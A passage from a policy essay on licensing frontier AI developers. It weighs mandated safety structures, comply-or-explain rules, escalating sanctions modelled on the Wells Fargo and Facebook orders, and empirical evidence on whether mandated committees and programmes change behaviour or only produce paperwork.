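Fixed structures suit large companies better than small ones. If a licence required a safety officer, a deputy, four independent testers and two auditors, those eight people would be 0.16% of a developer with 5,000 staff and 16% of one with 50. A threshold reduces this problem. ARI's would apply only to developers that had trained, or begun training, a model at the frontier scale and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But a well-funded company can reach that scale with a few hundred people, so some of the problem would remain.

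Mandated structures also become outdated quickly. A rule that requires human testers to run every final test might become harmful if AI systems became better testers, while a rule that let a company replace them freely might leave the next model's safety testing to the previous model. A legislature cannot settle this now, but it can let the regulator revise the conditions on a fixed cycle. It can also give them an expiry date, though the whole regime could then lapse through inaction. The Great American AI Act's three-year term looks too short for an authority that must first hire its experts, and ARI's blueprint would run for nine years.

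Legal liability can address some harms that mandated governance structures do not prevent. Mowshowitz reports with approval Amodei's proposal that companies remain liable for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI safety law. A developer could not then cite having a safety officer as a defence. Liability works less well for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds everything the company owns.

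### Comply or explain

A middle course is to name a structure and let companies depart from it if they give a good reason. Since the Cadbury Report of 1992, Britain has expected listed companies to follow a governance code or explain to their shareholders why they have not. The EU's code for AI is similar, since a signatory with a different structure loses only the presumption that it complies.

The British record shows a weakness in the approach. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Shareholders seemed to take little notice of the quality of these explanations. Most investors will not sell shares in a profitable company because it explained a departure poorly in its annual report.

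An AI authority would be a better audience than dispersed shareholders, because it could refuse the explanation. It should also receive the explanation before the company departs from the rule. A draft might run as follows:

> The licensee must have the governance structures in this schedule. It may replace a structure marked "adaptable" if the authority agrees in writing that the replacement protects safety at least as well. The licensee must explain who will do the work, how they will remain independent, and how the authority can check this. The authority's agreement lasts two years.

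Companies should not be able to adapt the safety officer's independence, her right to go to the regulator or the power to hold a disputed release. These are the terms a company under commercial pressure would most like to change, and they cost little even for a small company. Committee size, the choice between employed and outside auditors, and the way testers work with product teams could vary.

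For example, a developer with 60 staff that wanted an outside firm to do its internal audits would have to show that the firm sells it nothing else, can see the same records an employee would, and reports to the board. If several companies made similar requests and their audits went well, the authority could write the arrangement into the standard schedule. If a company argued only that its culture made an auditor unnecessary, the authority should refuse the request, because the claim about its culture would itself need an independent check.

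## Sanctions when a governance condition is broken

An authority that rejects a company's explanation needs a way to respond if the company goes ahead anyway. If it can only send a warning letter or close the company, it will mostly send letters. A licence therefore needs several sanctions of increasing severity, and the authority needs to be willing to use each of them.

### Six steps

| Step | What the authority does | A breach it might suit |
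|---|---|---|
| Correction order | Sets a deadline for fixing the problem | The company has not named a deputy safety officer |
| Fine | Charges the company for the breach, or for each day it continues | Managers keep leaving the safety officer out of release meetings |
| Limit on growth or new models | Lets existing services run but stops expansion until the company fixes the problem | The company releases a model that its board safety committee was holding up |
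| Personal penalty | Fines a manager or bars him from the industry | An executive hides a test result from the committee |
| Suspension | Stops the licensed activity for a time | The company keeps training models with nobody in the safety officer's post |
| Revocation | Ends the permission | The company deceives the authority again after a suspension |

The best-known case for such a ladder is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which argues that regulators should usually start with persuasion and escalate if a company does not cooperate. A regulator that has only a drastic sanction will seldom use it, and companies know this. The authority need not always start at the bottom of the ladder. If an executive has hidden evidence of danger, for example, persuasion is unlikely to work.

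Fines are easy to impose, but legislators often set them too low. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules on testing and deployment. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine general-purpose AI developers up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or fewer days at current revenue if the company has grown quickly since.

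Suppose a company can earn an extra $1.5 billion by releasing a model three weeks early without waiting for its committee, and the authority catches one such breach in three. The fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. But shareholders would bear that fine, and the managers who chose to skip the committee may have left before the company pays it.

### Why revocation is hard to use

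By the time a developer is large enough to need a licence, many other organisations probably depend on it. If the authority revoked the licence, software companies would lose their coding tools and hospitals might lose the system that summarises patients' records, though none of them had broken any rule. Customers would move to the remaining developers, which would then be even harder to shut down.

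The collapse of the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen shows how much damage the most severe sanction can do. In June 2002 an American jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. It gave up auditing public companies within months, and most of its roughly 85,000 staff worldwide had to find other employers. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to revive the firm. Large companies were left with four big audit firms to choose from instead of five, which gave prosecutors a good reason to hesitate before charging another one.

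Revoking an AI licence might not remove the danger. The company would still hold the model weights, while the people who knew how to protect them looked for other jobs. The licensing authority would have to require the company to keep paying its security staff until it had destroyed the weights or transferred them somewhere safe.

Revocation is still useful despite these difficulties, because a company that expects to lose its licence eventually has more reason to accept a lesser penalty. But the authority will mostly use intermediate sanctions. The most useful of these is probably the limit on growth, which American regulators have imposed on a very large bank.

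### The cap on Wells Fargo

Staff at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to stop growing until it improved its governance. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) put much of the blame on the lack of an effective firm-wide risk management framework, which had kept serious compliance failures from being properly reported to the board.

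The order capped the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, roughly $1.95 trillion, but the bank could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the Federal Reserve sent each of them a letter saying that the board had not met its expectations. The Federal Reserve also publicly criticised John Stumpf, the former chairman and chief executive, and a former lead independent director.

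The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) called the limit on growth unprecedented and noted that the order itself did not require the bank to replace four directors, although the Federal Reserve announced their replacement the same day. According to Wells Fargo's *CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway to enhance company’s compliance*, the bank had already separated the roles of chairman and chief executive and elected six new independent directors in 2017. The Federal Reserve evidently thought that new directors were not enough.

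To get the cap lifted, the bank first had to submit, within 60 days, plans for better board oversight and risk management, as Auto Finance News reported. Once the Federal Reserve approved the plans, outside reviewers had to confirm that the bank had adopted and implemented them. After the cap came off, a second outside review would examine whether the improvements were effective and likely to last.

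The bank's announcement gave 30 September 2018 as the deadline for the first review. The Federal Reserve (2025) did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, when it had considered the outside reviews and finished its own assessment. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026. By then, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bank had completed both reviews and shown that the changes made its risk management effective.

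The cap had two advantages over a fine. It cost the bank more the longer the problems lasted, and customers could keep using their accounts. The Federal Reserve could also adjust it, and in April 2020 let the bank exclude certain emergency small-business loans from the capped total so that the sanction would not keep pandemic relief from customers.

But a company under a cap may still take a long time to improve. In April 2018, Wells Fargo's other main supervisor, the OCC, issued a separate order that described failings in the bank's compliance management as "reckless unsafe or unsound practices" (OCC, 2018). In 2021, more than three years after the cap was imposed, the OCC fined the bank $250 million, partly for violating that order. Nobody can know whether the bank would have moved more slowly without the cap, but even this painful sanction did not produce a quick repair.

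### Facebook's privacy order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, imposed much more detailed structures on Facebook. It alleged that the company had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their personal information. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to a 20-year settlement and a $5 billion penalty, which the commissioners approved by three votes to two.

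The penalty was the largest any company had faced for violating consumers' privacy, but it was only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. ETCentric's *Facebook Agrees to Record FTC Fine, Extensive Oversight* (2019) relayed the New York Times' complaint that the fine was a fraction of what the company earned in a year.

The structures were more unusual than the fine. As the FTC (2019) described them, they included:

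| Structure | Terms |
|---|---|
| Board privacy committee | Independent members, whom an independent nominating committee appoints and only a supermajority of the board can remove |
| Compliance officers | The privacy committee approves them, and only that committee can remove them |
| Certifications | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers separately certify compliance every quarter and every year |
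| Outside assessor | Examines the privacy programme every two years, using its own testing, and reports to the committee every quarter |
| Product reviews | The company reviews the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and documents its decisions |

The chief executive cannot dismiss the compliance officers, which is close to the protection a safety officer would need. The rules for the assessor are also good, since the assessor must not rely mainly on what managers tell it and the FTC can approve or remove it. According to an FTC fact sheet, the privacy committee can also remove the assessor, but only with the agency's approval.

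Anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties. This gives Zuckerberg a reason to ask his staff hard questions before signing, though the penalties are for making a false statement, not for running a poor privacy programme. A chief executive whose staff had kept problems from him might sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith.

In May 2023 the FTC (2023) alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order as well. The outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme, which the FTC considered broad and serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The FTC redacted much of the public document, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2023) pointed out, so this is hard to judge from outside. A letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by EPIC, quotes the assessor's view that the programme needed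 "substantial additional work".

Two other allegations are weaker evidence about the structures because of their timing. One was that Meta misled parents between 2017 and 2019, before the new order took effect, about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app. The other was that some app developers kept access to users' data until mid-2020, only shortly after the order took effect. The assessor's findings are better evidence, but they can support two views. Meta had a committee, protected officers and certifications, and allegedly still lacked an effective programme. However, the FTC learned of the weaknesses partly because its order had put an assessor inside the company.

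The FTC then proposed a sanction similar to the Wells Fargo cap, which would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a critique by the law firm Kelley Drye, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The objection has some force, because an assessor that feared blame for a later scandal could keep finding gaps, while one that wanted to keep its contract might stop looking for them. The division of work at Wells Fargo was better, since the reviewers reported and the Federal Reserve decided.

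The FTC also faced challenges to its legal authority. Commissioner Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, wrote that the proposal rested on Facebook's alleged violations and the assessor's findings. He voted to begin the process but questioned the agency's authority to make the changes, Common Dreams reported. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, reported that on 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing before a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the limit on launches, it does not appear to be in force.

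The FTC was trying to add a sanction to a settlement that a court had already approved. A licensing law could avoid much of this dispute by giving the authority power from the start to limit releases, and by specifying which court hears appeals and whether the limit stays in place during an appeal.

Meta has since accepted another outside auditor. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) describes an August 2026 settlement under which Meta, which denied wrongdoing, expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. Meta and a committee of states will jointly choose the auditor, who will publish summaries of its reports and review Meta's plans for correcting any material failures. Similar summaries would have helped outsiders judge the FTC's claims in 2023.

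### Personal responsibility in British finance

Fines and caps fall on the company, so the managers responsible may suffer little. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because committees had made many of the important decisions and each member could blame the others. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

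A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post that the regime covers. Each senior manager has a statement of their personal responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of how the statements fit together, so that no important duty is left unassigned. Aviation's accountable executive answers for the whole operation, whereas the British regime also divides responsibility among the people below the chief executive.

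If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator.

Suppose the head of training at an AI company is responsible for telling the safety officer before each large run, and one run starts without the notice. If he had set up an automatic alert, tested it and fixed earlier faults, he would probably have taken reasonable steps. If, a year earlier, he had asked a deputy to handle the notices and never checked, he probably would not have.

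Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's complaint. He kept his job. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a later ban on him for approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

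The third well-known case is more relevant to AI companies. In 2018 TSB, another British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, leaving many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the new system. An AI executive who relied on another team's assurances when releasing a model could fail in the same way.

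Official reviews are favourable, but they rely heavily on what firms report about themselves. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave well or that cases are hard to prove. Firms also complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government and regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the burden.

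American regulators can also punish individuals, but they do so without a map of responsibilities drawn up in advance. Stumpf resigned from Wells Fargo in October 2016, but the OCC did not announce his $17.5 million penalty and lifetime ban from banking until January 2020.

### Prison terms and the "corporate death penalty"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than the British regime. People who broke or tried to evade its pauses and prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' press release, as reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violated the law recklessly.

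British law has a similar offence for bankers, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. It applies to a senior manager who makes a decision that causes the bank to fail, knowing that it could. The manager's conduct must also fall far below what could reasonably be expected. No prosecution under it appears to have reached court since it came into force in 2016. A prosecutor would have to show which decision caused the bank to fail, and large institutions rarely fail because of one decision.

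Companies would face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. This is harsher than revoking a licence, which still lets the company do other work, so the government would find it harder to use.

The bill includes some intermediate sanctions. According to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorisation or forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and the new department could order it to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that individual employees could also face a ten-year ban from the industry. Most researchers would probably find a ban a more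 believable threat than prison, because a regulator could impose it without having to persuade a jury.

According to the bill's sponsors and reporters, these penalties target forbidden systems and unauthorised development. They would suit a governance breach poorly. A company should not face dissolution because its safety officer has resigned, and the threat of prison for a wrong judgement might deter good candidates from the job. A licence could reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly lie to the authority, destroy records or restart work that the authority has stopped.

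### A cap on an AI developer

A bank's total assets are a fairly natural thing to cap because its accounts already report them. An AI authority would have to choose what to limit, and the developer could get round each choice in a different way:

| What the authority limits | How it checks | How the company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each training run | Records of chip use, from the company and its cloud suppliers | Split one run into several stages, or find methods that need less computation |
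| Total computation for training each quarter | The same records | Label training as research or as ordinary use of a model |
| New releases | Public announcements and customers' access | Improve an old model under its existing name |

The authority should match the limit to the breach. If the company overruled its committee to release a model, the authority should limit releases and let training continue. If the company started a dangerous run without telling its safety officer, the authority should limit training, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. A limit on training would also free chips that the company could use for the safety tests it had neglected.

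The length of a training cap would matter far more than the length of the Wells Fargo cap did. If training computation keeps doubling every six months, a developer that could not exceed its previous largest run would be at a sixteenth of the trend after two years. If the cap lasted as long as the bank's, the trend would double more than 14 times, growing by a factor of over 16,000. A training cap that lasted several years would come close to revocation. It would put great pressure on the company to fix its governance quickly, but the authority would also owe the company a prompt decision.

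A licence condition might run as follows:

> While a restriction is in force, the licensee must not begin a training run that uses more computation than its largest run before the breach, and must not release a new model or make an existing one significantly more capable. The licensee may still repair a safety or security fault if the safety officer certifies that this is the purpose of the change. The authority must lift the restriction once it finds that the structure named in its notice has worked for 90 days. It must decide within 20 working days of an application and give reasons if it refuses. The restriction continues during an appeal unless a court suspends it.

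An authority would usually apply only the half of the first paragraph that fits the breach. It should add together all the stages of training that contribute to one model, including work by a parent company or a contractor. The condition doesn't stop a capped developer from finding more efficient methods, so its models could still improve somewhat. That seems acceptable, because the purpose is to penalise delay without freezing research.

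The exemption for repairs would cause arguments. A change that stops a model from leaking private data is plainly a repair, but the company might include it in an update that also makes the model better at programming. The safety officer would have to refuse to certify the combined update and ask for the repair on its own. If the company's breach was ignoring or removing its safety officer, someone appointed by the authority should certify repairs until the company has a properly protected officer again.

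### Checking that the repair is real

The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap before the second outside review had tested whether the changes would last. An AI company could fill its posts and approve new procedures in a month, so the authority should want some evidence that the procedures work before it lifts a restriction.

Waiting for genuine warnings may not provide this evidence, since 90 days could pass without a serious one. The authority could, for example, have outside testers place 20 realistic warnings in the company over three months, such as an alarming test result or an engineer's report that someone has switched off a filter. Only a few people at the authority would know which warnings were staged. The licence requires each warning to reach the safety officer within a day, and the authority would count how many do.

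If only 70% of such warnings normally got through, the chance of all 20 arriving would be less than one in 1,000. If 95% got through, it would be about 36%. A perfect result would therefore show, at the 95% confidence level, that at least 86% of similar warnings reach the officer. To show that at least 95% do, about 60 warnings in a row would have to arrive, and a test that long would probably be too disruptive. The test also shows only that warnings reach the officer, so the authority would still have to find out what managers do with them.

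To test the new committee, the authority could go back to the decision that caused the breach. An outside reviewer would give the committee the evidence that its predecessors had, or should have had, and ask it to decide again. The members would know what answer the authority hoped for, so the reviewer would learn little from their vote and more from their questions, especially whether they asked for the missing test or noticed that the officer's opinion was not in the file. The reviewer should also compare the staff and computing power promised to the safety team with what it received during the 90 days.

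The company can reasonably pay the reviewer, but the authority alone should choose and dismiss it. The reviewer should work from its own tests, as the FTC required of Facebook's assessor, and publish a summary that leaves out attack methods and trade secrets.

A company that has satisfied the authority may let the new structure weaken once the restriction is lifted. The authority could repeat a smaller version of the test, unannounced, after six months and again after 18. If the company failed badly, the authority would reimpose the restriction at once, and the company would have to apply again to have it lifted.

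## Do mandated structures change behaviour or only produce paperwork?

An authority needs staged warnings because a company can create a safety structure and then leave it unused, which sociologists call decoupling. If laws mostly produce decoupled structures, licensing AI developers for having the right committees and officers would mainly produce paperwork. Studies of factories and offices suggest that decoupling happens often, but that regulators can do a good deal to prevent it.

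### Rules nobody follows and rules that do not help

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that meets these expectations looks legitimate, attracts resources more easily and is more likely to survive. But the expected structures can get in the way of the work or contradict one another. Organisations cope by keeping these structures separate from daily work and avoiding close inspection, so that everyone can keep assuming in good faith that all is well.

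A safety committee can fail to control releases without anyone lying about its work. Suppose an AI developer sets one up because investors and governments expect it. The committee meets every quarter, reads its papers and keeps honest minutes, but the head of product agrees release dates with the engineers in a weekly call that no committee member joins. Someone who read only the minutes would wrongly think that the committee controlled releases.

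On this theory, a mandate could make decoupling more likely, because it increases the reward for having the structure without making the structure more useful to the managers who work under it. A licence would be an extreme case, since a company without the structure could not operate.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but doing so does little to achieve the rule's purpose. They think means-ends decoupling is becoming more common because outsiders now press organisations harder to do what their policies promise.

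An inspector who reads the test logs can catch a developer that skips the biology tests in its safety framework. Another developer might run every test, leaving complete logs, and still release a dangerous model, because the tests are multiple-choice questions that reveal little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. This second failure is probably the more serious danger for an AI licence, since the science of evaluating models is young, but most of the evidence from other industries concerns rules that companies did not follow.

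Decoupling can be unintentional. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Some managers faked compliance, mainly where outsiders could not see what the company was doing. Others drifted into it because outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about how to respond. A fine might stop the first group, but the second needs clearer instructions, so an authority has reason to find out why a structure is idle before choosing a sanction.

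### Compliance programmes as a legal defence

American law has rewarded companies for having compliance structures. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, for example, a convicted company can receive a lighter sentence if it had an "effective" programme for preventing and detecting crime. The programme can count as effective even if it missed the crime that led to the conviction.

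Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that little evidence supports reducing a company's legal liability because it has a compliance programme. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, while courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether one works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a programme as insurance and keep breaking it. Honest companies lose too, because they have to buy extra programmes they may not need in case an employee breaks the law.

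She gives two reasons why a company might prefer a programme that does not work. Breaking the law may be profitable if penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Or managers may gain from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. The second reason applies to an AI executive whose bonus depends on a launch date if the model later causes harm.

Krawiec objects to treating the existence of a compliance programme as evidence of good conduct, though she thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations and may use their programmes to do so. A licence that protected a developer from lawsuits because it had a safety officer would have the same flaw. Amodei's proposal on liability would avoid it. A licensing authority also has an advantage over a court, because it can examine a structure while the company is using it.

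### California's injury prevention programmes

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program, which is a small safety management system. The employer must name the people responsible for it, talk to staff about hazards, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries, and train workers. The requirement covers offices as well as steelworks.

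Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues assessed the mandate for RAND in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012) and found no improvement in California's rate of workplace deaths relative to other states after the rule took effect. In construction, the industry with the most deaths, the change in California's rate from the late 1980s to the early 1990s was about average for a large state. The figures here come from their October 2011 draft, which RAND had not yet formally reviewed.

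Weak enforcement may explain why. The state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so an average workplace could expect to wait nearly 80 years for an inspection. The median penalty for having no written programme was $140, which made the expected penalty less than $2 a year. Over two decades, inspectors on first visits became no less likely to find the written programme missing.

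Inspectors also tended to check only the document. One official told the researchers, "You either have your piece of paper or you don't." Agency policy was to cite an employer for failing at a particular duty, such as training, only if the failure was serious. The agency also measured inspectors' productivity partly by how many inspections they completed, so an inspector who spent an extra afternoon asking how the programme worked might get no credit for it.

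The researchers then looked at individual workplaces and separated employers whom inspectors had cited for lacking the document from employers cited only for failing at specific duties:

| | Cited for having no written programme | Cited only for failing at specific duties |
|---|---|---|
| Injury record before the inspection | Better than other inspected workplaces | Worse, especially where the employer had not trained staff or investigated accidents |
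| Change in injury rate afterwards | None that the researchers could detect | About 20% lower |
| How common the citation was | About two-thirds of inspections that found any violation of the rule | About 5% of all inspections |

The 20% fall in injuries comes from a sample of 475 workplaces where no accident had prompted the inspection. I converted it from the researchers' estimate, and their draft gives both 22% and 26% for the same result. For a workplace with 100 employees, that is a little under one fewer injury a year. The fall was larger, roughly 36%, where inspectors cited a failure to train workers.

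These results are encouraging but fragile. If the citations had no effect, differences this large would still appear about 7% or 8% of the time. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this kind and four were significant at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about one, though the comparisons overlapped. A second dataset showed no effect, but it was missing perhaps a quarter of injury reports because employers and insurers had not submitted them.

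The cited workplaces might also have improved even without the inspection, because their earlier records were unusually bad and a bad year is often followed by a better one. But an employer who starts taking the programme seriously may record injuries it used to ignore, which would hide some of the benefit.

Employers without a written programme had fewer recorded injuries, even though inspectors found about twice as many other violations at their workplaces. The lower injury counts may partly reflect poor record-keeping, because more than half of these employers had fewer than 20 employees, and small employers tend to report injuries less completely.

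An AI authority could avoid California's main problem, since it would have perhaps five developers to inspect instead of 700,000 workplaces. It could still repeat the agency's other mistake by checking each developer's documents every month and never asking what people do with them.

### Committees in three states

Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Oregon provide evidence about joint safety committees, on which workers and managers sit together.

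Boden, Hall and colleagues (1984) studied 127 Massachusetts manufacturers in *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* and found virtually no link between having a committee and the number of safety complaints or serious citations. They then interviewed committee members at 13 of the firms and found fewer complaints and citations where members thought their committee was effective. That could mean that good committees make factories safer, or that people in safe factories think well of their committees.

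Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered a 5% discount on injury insurance to employers that set up a certified safety committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) compared firms that joined with firms that did not, matched by their estimated probability of joining. Injury rates fell no faster among the firms that joined. But in an audited sample, rates fell more at firms that followed the programme's requirements well than at those that followed them badly. The researchers concluded that the programme probably does prevent injuries, but that too few firms complied to affect the overall result. Liu and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version using data from 1996 to 2006.

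A discount for having a committee is close to what Krawiec warned about, because a firm receives it whether or not the committee does anything. The comparison between firms that comply well and firms that comply poorly is less reliable than it looks, because a firm that runs its committee well probably runs other things well too.

Oregon began requiring safety committees in 1991. Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?*, compared safety inspection records from the two years before and after the mandate took effect. Enforcement became considerably stronger in workplaces with unions, but only slightly stronger in those without. The mandate's effect therefore seems to have depended on whether workers were already organised, though Weil measured enforcement, not injuries, and other changes in Oregon over those years may have contributed.

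A worker on a safety committee can point out a hazard at less risk to herself if a union will defend her when her manager objects. Most AI researchers have no union, so a licence would have to give them some of the same protection through the safety officer, the whistleblower rules and access to the regulator.

### Naming somebody responsible

Some of the best-known evidence on responsibility comes from efforts to promote more women and black employees. *Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 private American employers from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of which diversity programmes each had used and when. This made it possible to compare each employer before and after it adopted a programme.

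Programmes that made particular people responsible, such as a diversity manager or a committee with a duty to act, produced the broadest gains. Diversity committees raised the odds that managers were white women by about 19%, black women by about 27% and black men by about 12%. Training to reduce managers' bias was among the least effective measures. Training, mentoring and networking programmes all worked better at employers that had also made somebody responsible. The lesson, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), is that organisations should hold themselves responsible for setting and meeting their own goals.

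Bias seminars have little in common with the training in the California study, which had one of the strongest links with fewer injuries, so the two findings need not conflict. A worker who learns to lock a machine before cleaning it uses that skill the same day, whereas a bias seminar asks a manager to change his attitudes, and nobody checks afterwards whether he has. An AI licence should therefore probably put more weight on whether testers know how to run a difficult evaluation than on whether all staff have watched a video on safety culture.

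The comparison with AI is limited because a developer cannot count the catastrophes its safety officer prevented, whereas an employer can count its managers every year to see whether a committee is succeeding. An accountable person is likely to do less when nobody can measure the result. The evidence on chief risk officers in banks, whose goals are nearly as hard to measure, is accordingly more mixed.

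### Self-policing under surveillance

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

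The finding about threats is a problem for a licence, which is an explicit threat by design. A company that appoints a safety officer only to get permission may be less committed to her than one that wanted her anyway. The finding about poor compliers is a bigger problem, because an authority most wants to change the companies least inclined to change. But heavy surveillance helped, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A licence could apply the findings on threats and surveillance by having inspectors present often and keeping heavy sanctions in reserve, so that managers mostly deal with inspectors asking questions.

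*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) has the strongest design in this literature, and it tested the effect of inspections. It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The inspectors checked physical hazards as well as prevention programmes, so the study cannot isolate the programmes' effect.

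### Why comparisons of volunteers mislead

Well-run companies tend to adopt safety structures first, so comparing companies with and without a structure can make a useless one look effective. Suppose 50 careful companies have two accidents a year each and 50 careless ones have six. Forty of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones set up a safety committee that does nothing. The companies with a committee then average 2.8 accidents a year, and those without average 5.2.

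The companies with committees average 2.8 accidents and those without average 5.2, so the committee appears to cut accidents by 46% even though it has no effect. If a law made all 100 companies adopt a committee, the overall average would stay at four.

Researchers have three main ways round this. They can follow the same company over time, as Kalev and her colleagues did. This controls for differences that never change, such as a company's industry, but not for changes that coincide with the new structure. For example, an employer may appoint a diversity manager in the same year that a new chief executive starts to care about diversity. Researchers can also match companies that look alike, as in the Pennsylvania study, but only on characteristics they can observe. Or they can use a case where something other than the company's own character decided which companies had the structure.

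The random inspections in California fit that last description best. Oregon's mandate and the comparison of California with other states also avoid the problem of volunteers, though other changes in a state can affect the results. The same is true of Bennear's study of pollution planning laws, which found a real but temporary improvement. The evidence is much thinner for the structures most like those in an AI licence. In the study of the Dodd-Frank Act, only four banks had to appoint a risk officer because of the law.

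If a licence covers only five AI developers, there will be too few cases for any of these designs to provide a convincing statistical test, so an authority will have to look inside each company for signs that its behaviour has changed.

### What goes with real effects

The studies point to several features of structures that work, with unequal support:

| Feature | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
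| Inspectors who look past the document | Fairly strong: random inspections, closer citations in California and audited firms in Pennsylvania agree | Only the random inspections rule out other explanations well |
| A named person responsible | Moderate: broad gains across 708 employers | The goal was easy to count |
| Workers who can speak safely | Modest: Oregon's mandate did much more where there were unions | The outcome was enforcement, not injuries |
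| Money, staff and rank | Modest: banks whose risk officers had more rank and pay took less extreme risk | Careful banks may have chosen strong officers |
| Training in a specific task | Modest: the largest fall in injuries in the California sample | A second dataset did not confirm it |

The evidence that a safety officer needs money and staff is surprisingly thin. None of the studies gave some safety teams more resources than others. A licence should still require both, mainly because the officer's tests cannot run without computing power.

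Mendeloff and his colleagues also suggest that when inspectors find a hazard, they should ask managers how the prevention programme allowed it to appear, as British safety inspectors do with an employer's written risk assessment. Because the question is about an actual hazard, a manager cannot answer it well just by producing the document.

The method would suit AI companies. When a model in training reaches the live internet, as OpenAI's did in September, an inspector could ask who had reviewed the network configuration, whether the safety team had seen it, and which step in the company's process should have caught the mistake. If nobody could name such a step, the process is probably missing one, whereas a step that was named but not carried out would show that the process was decoupled from practice.

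### Signs to look for in an AI company

An authority would want evidence that a safety structure has changed something. Outsiders can see little of it at present:

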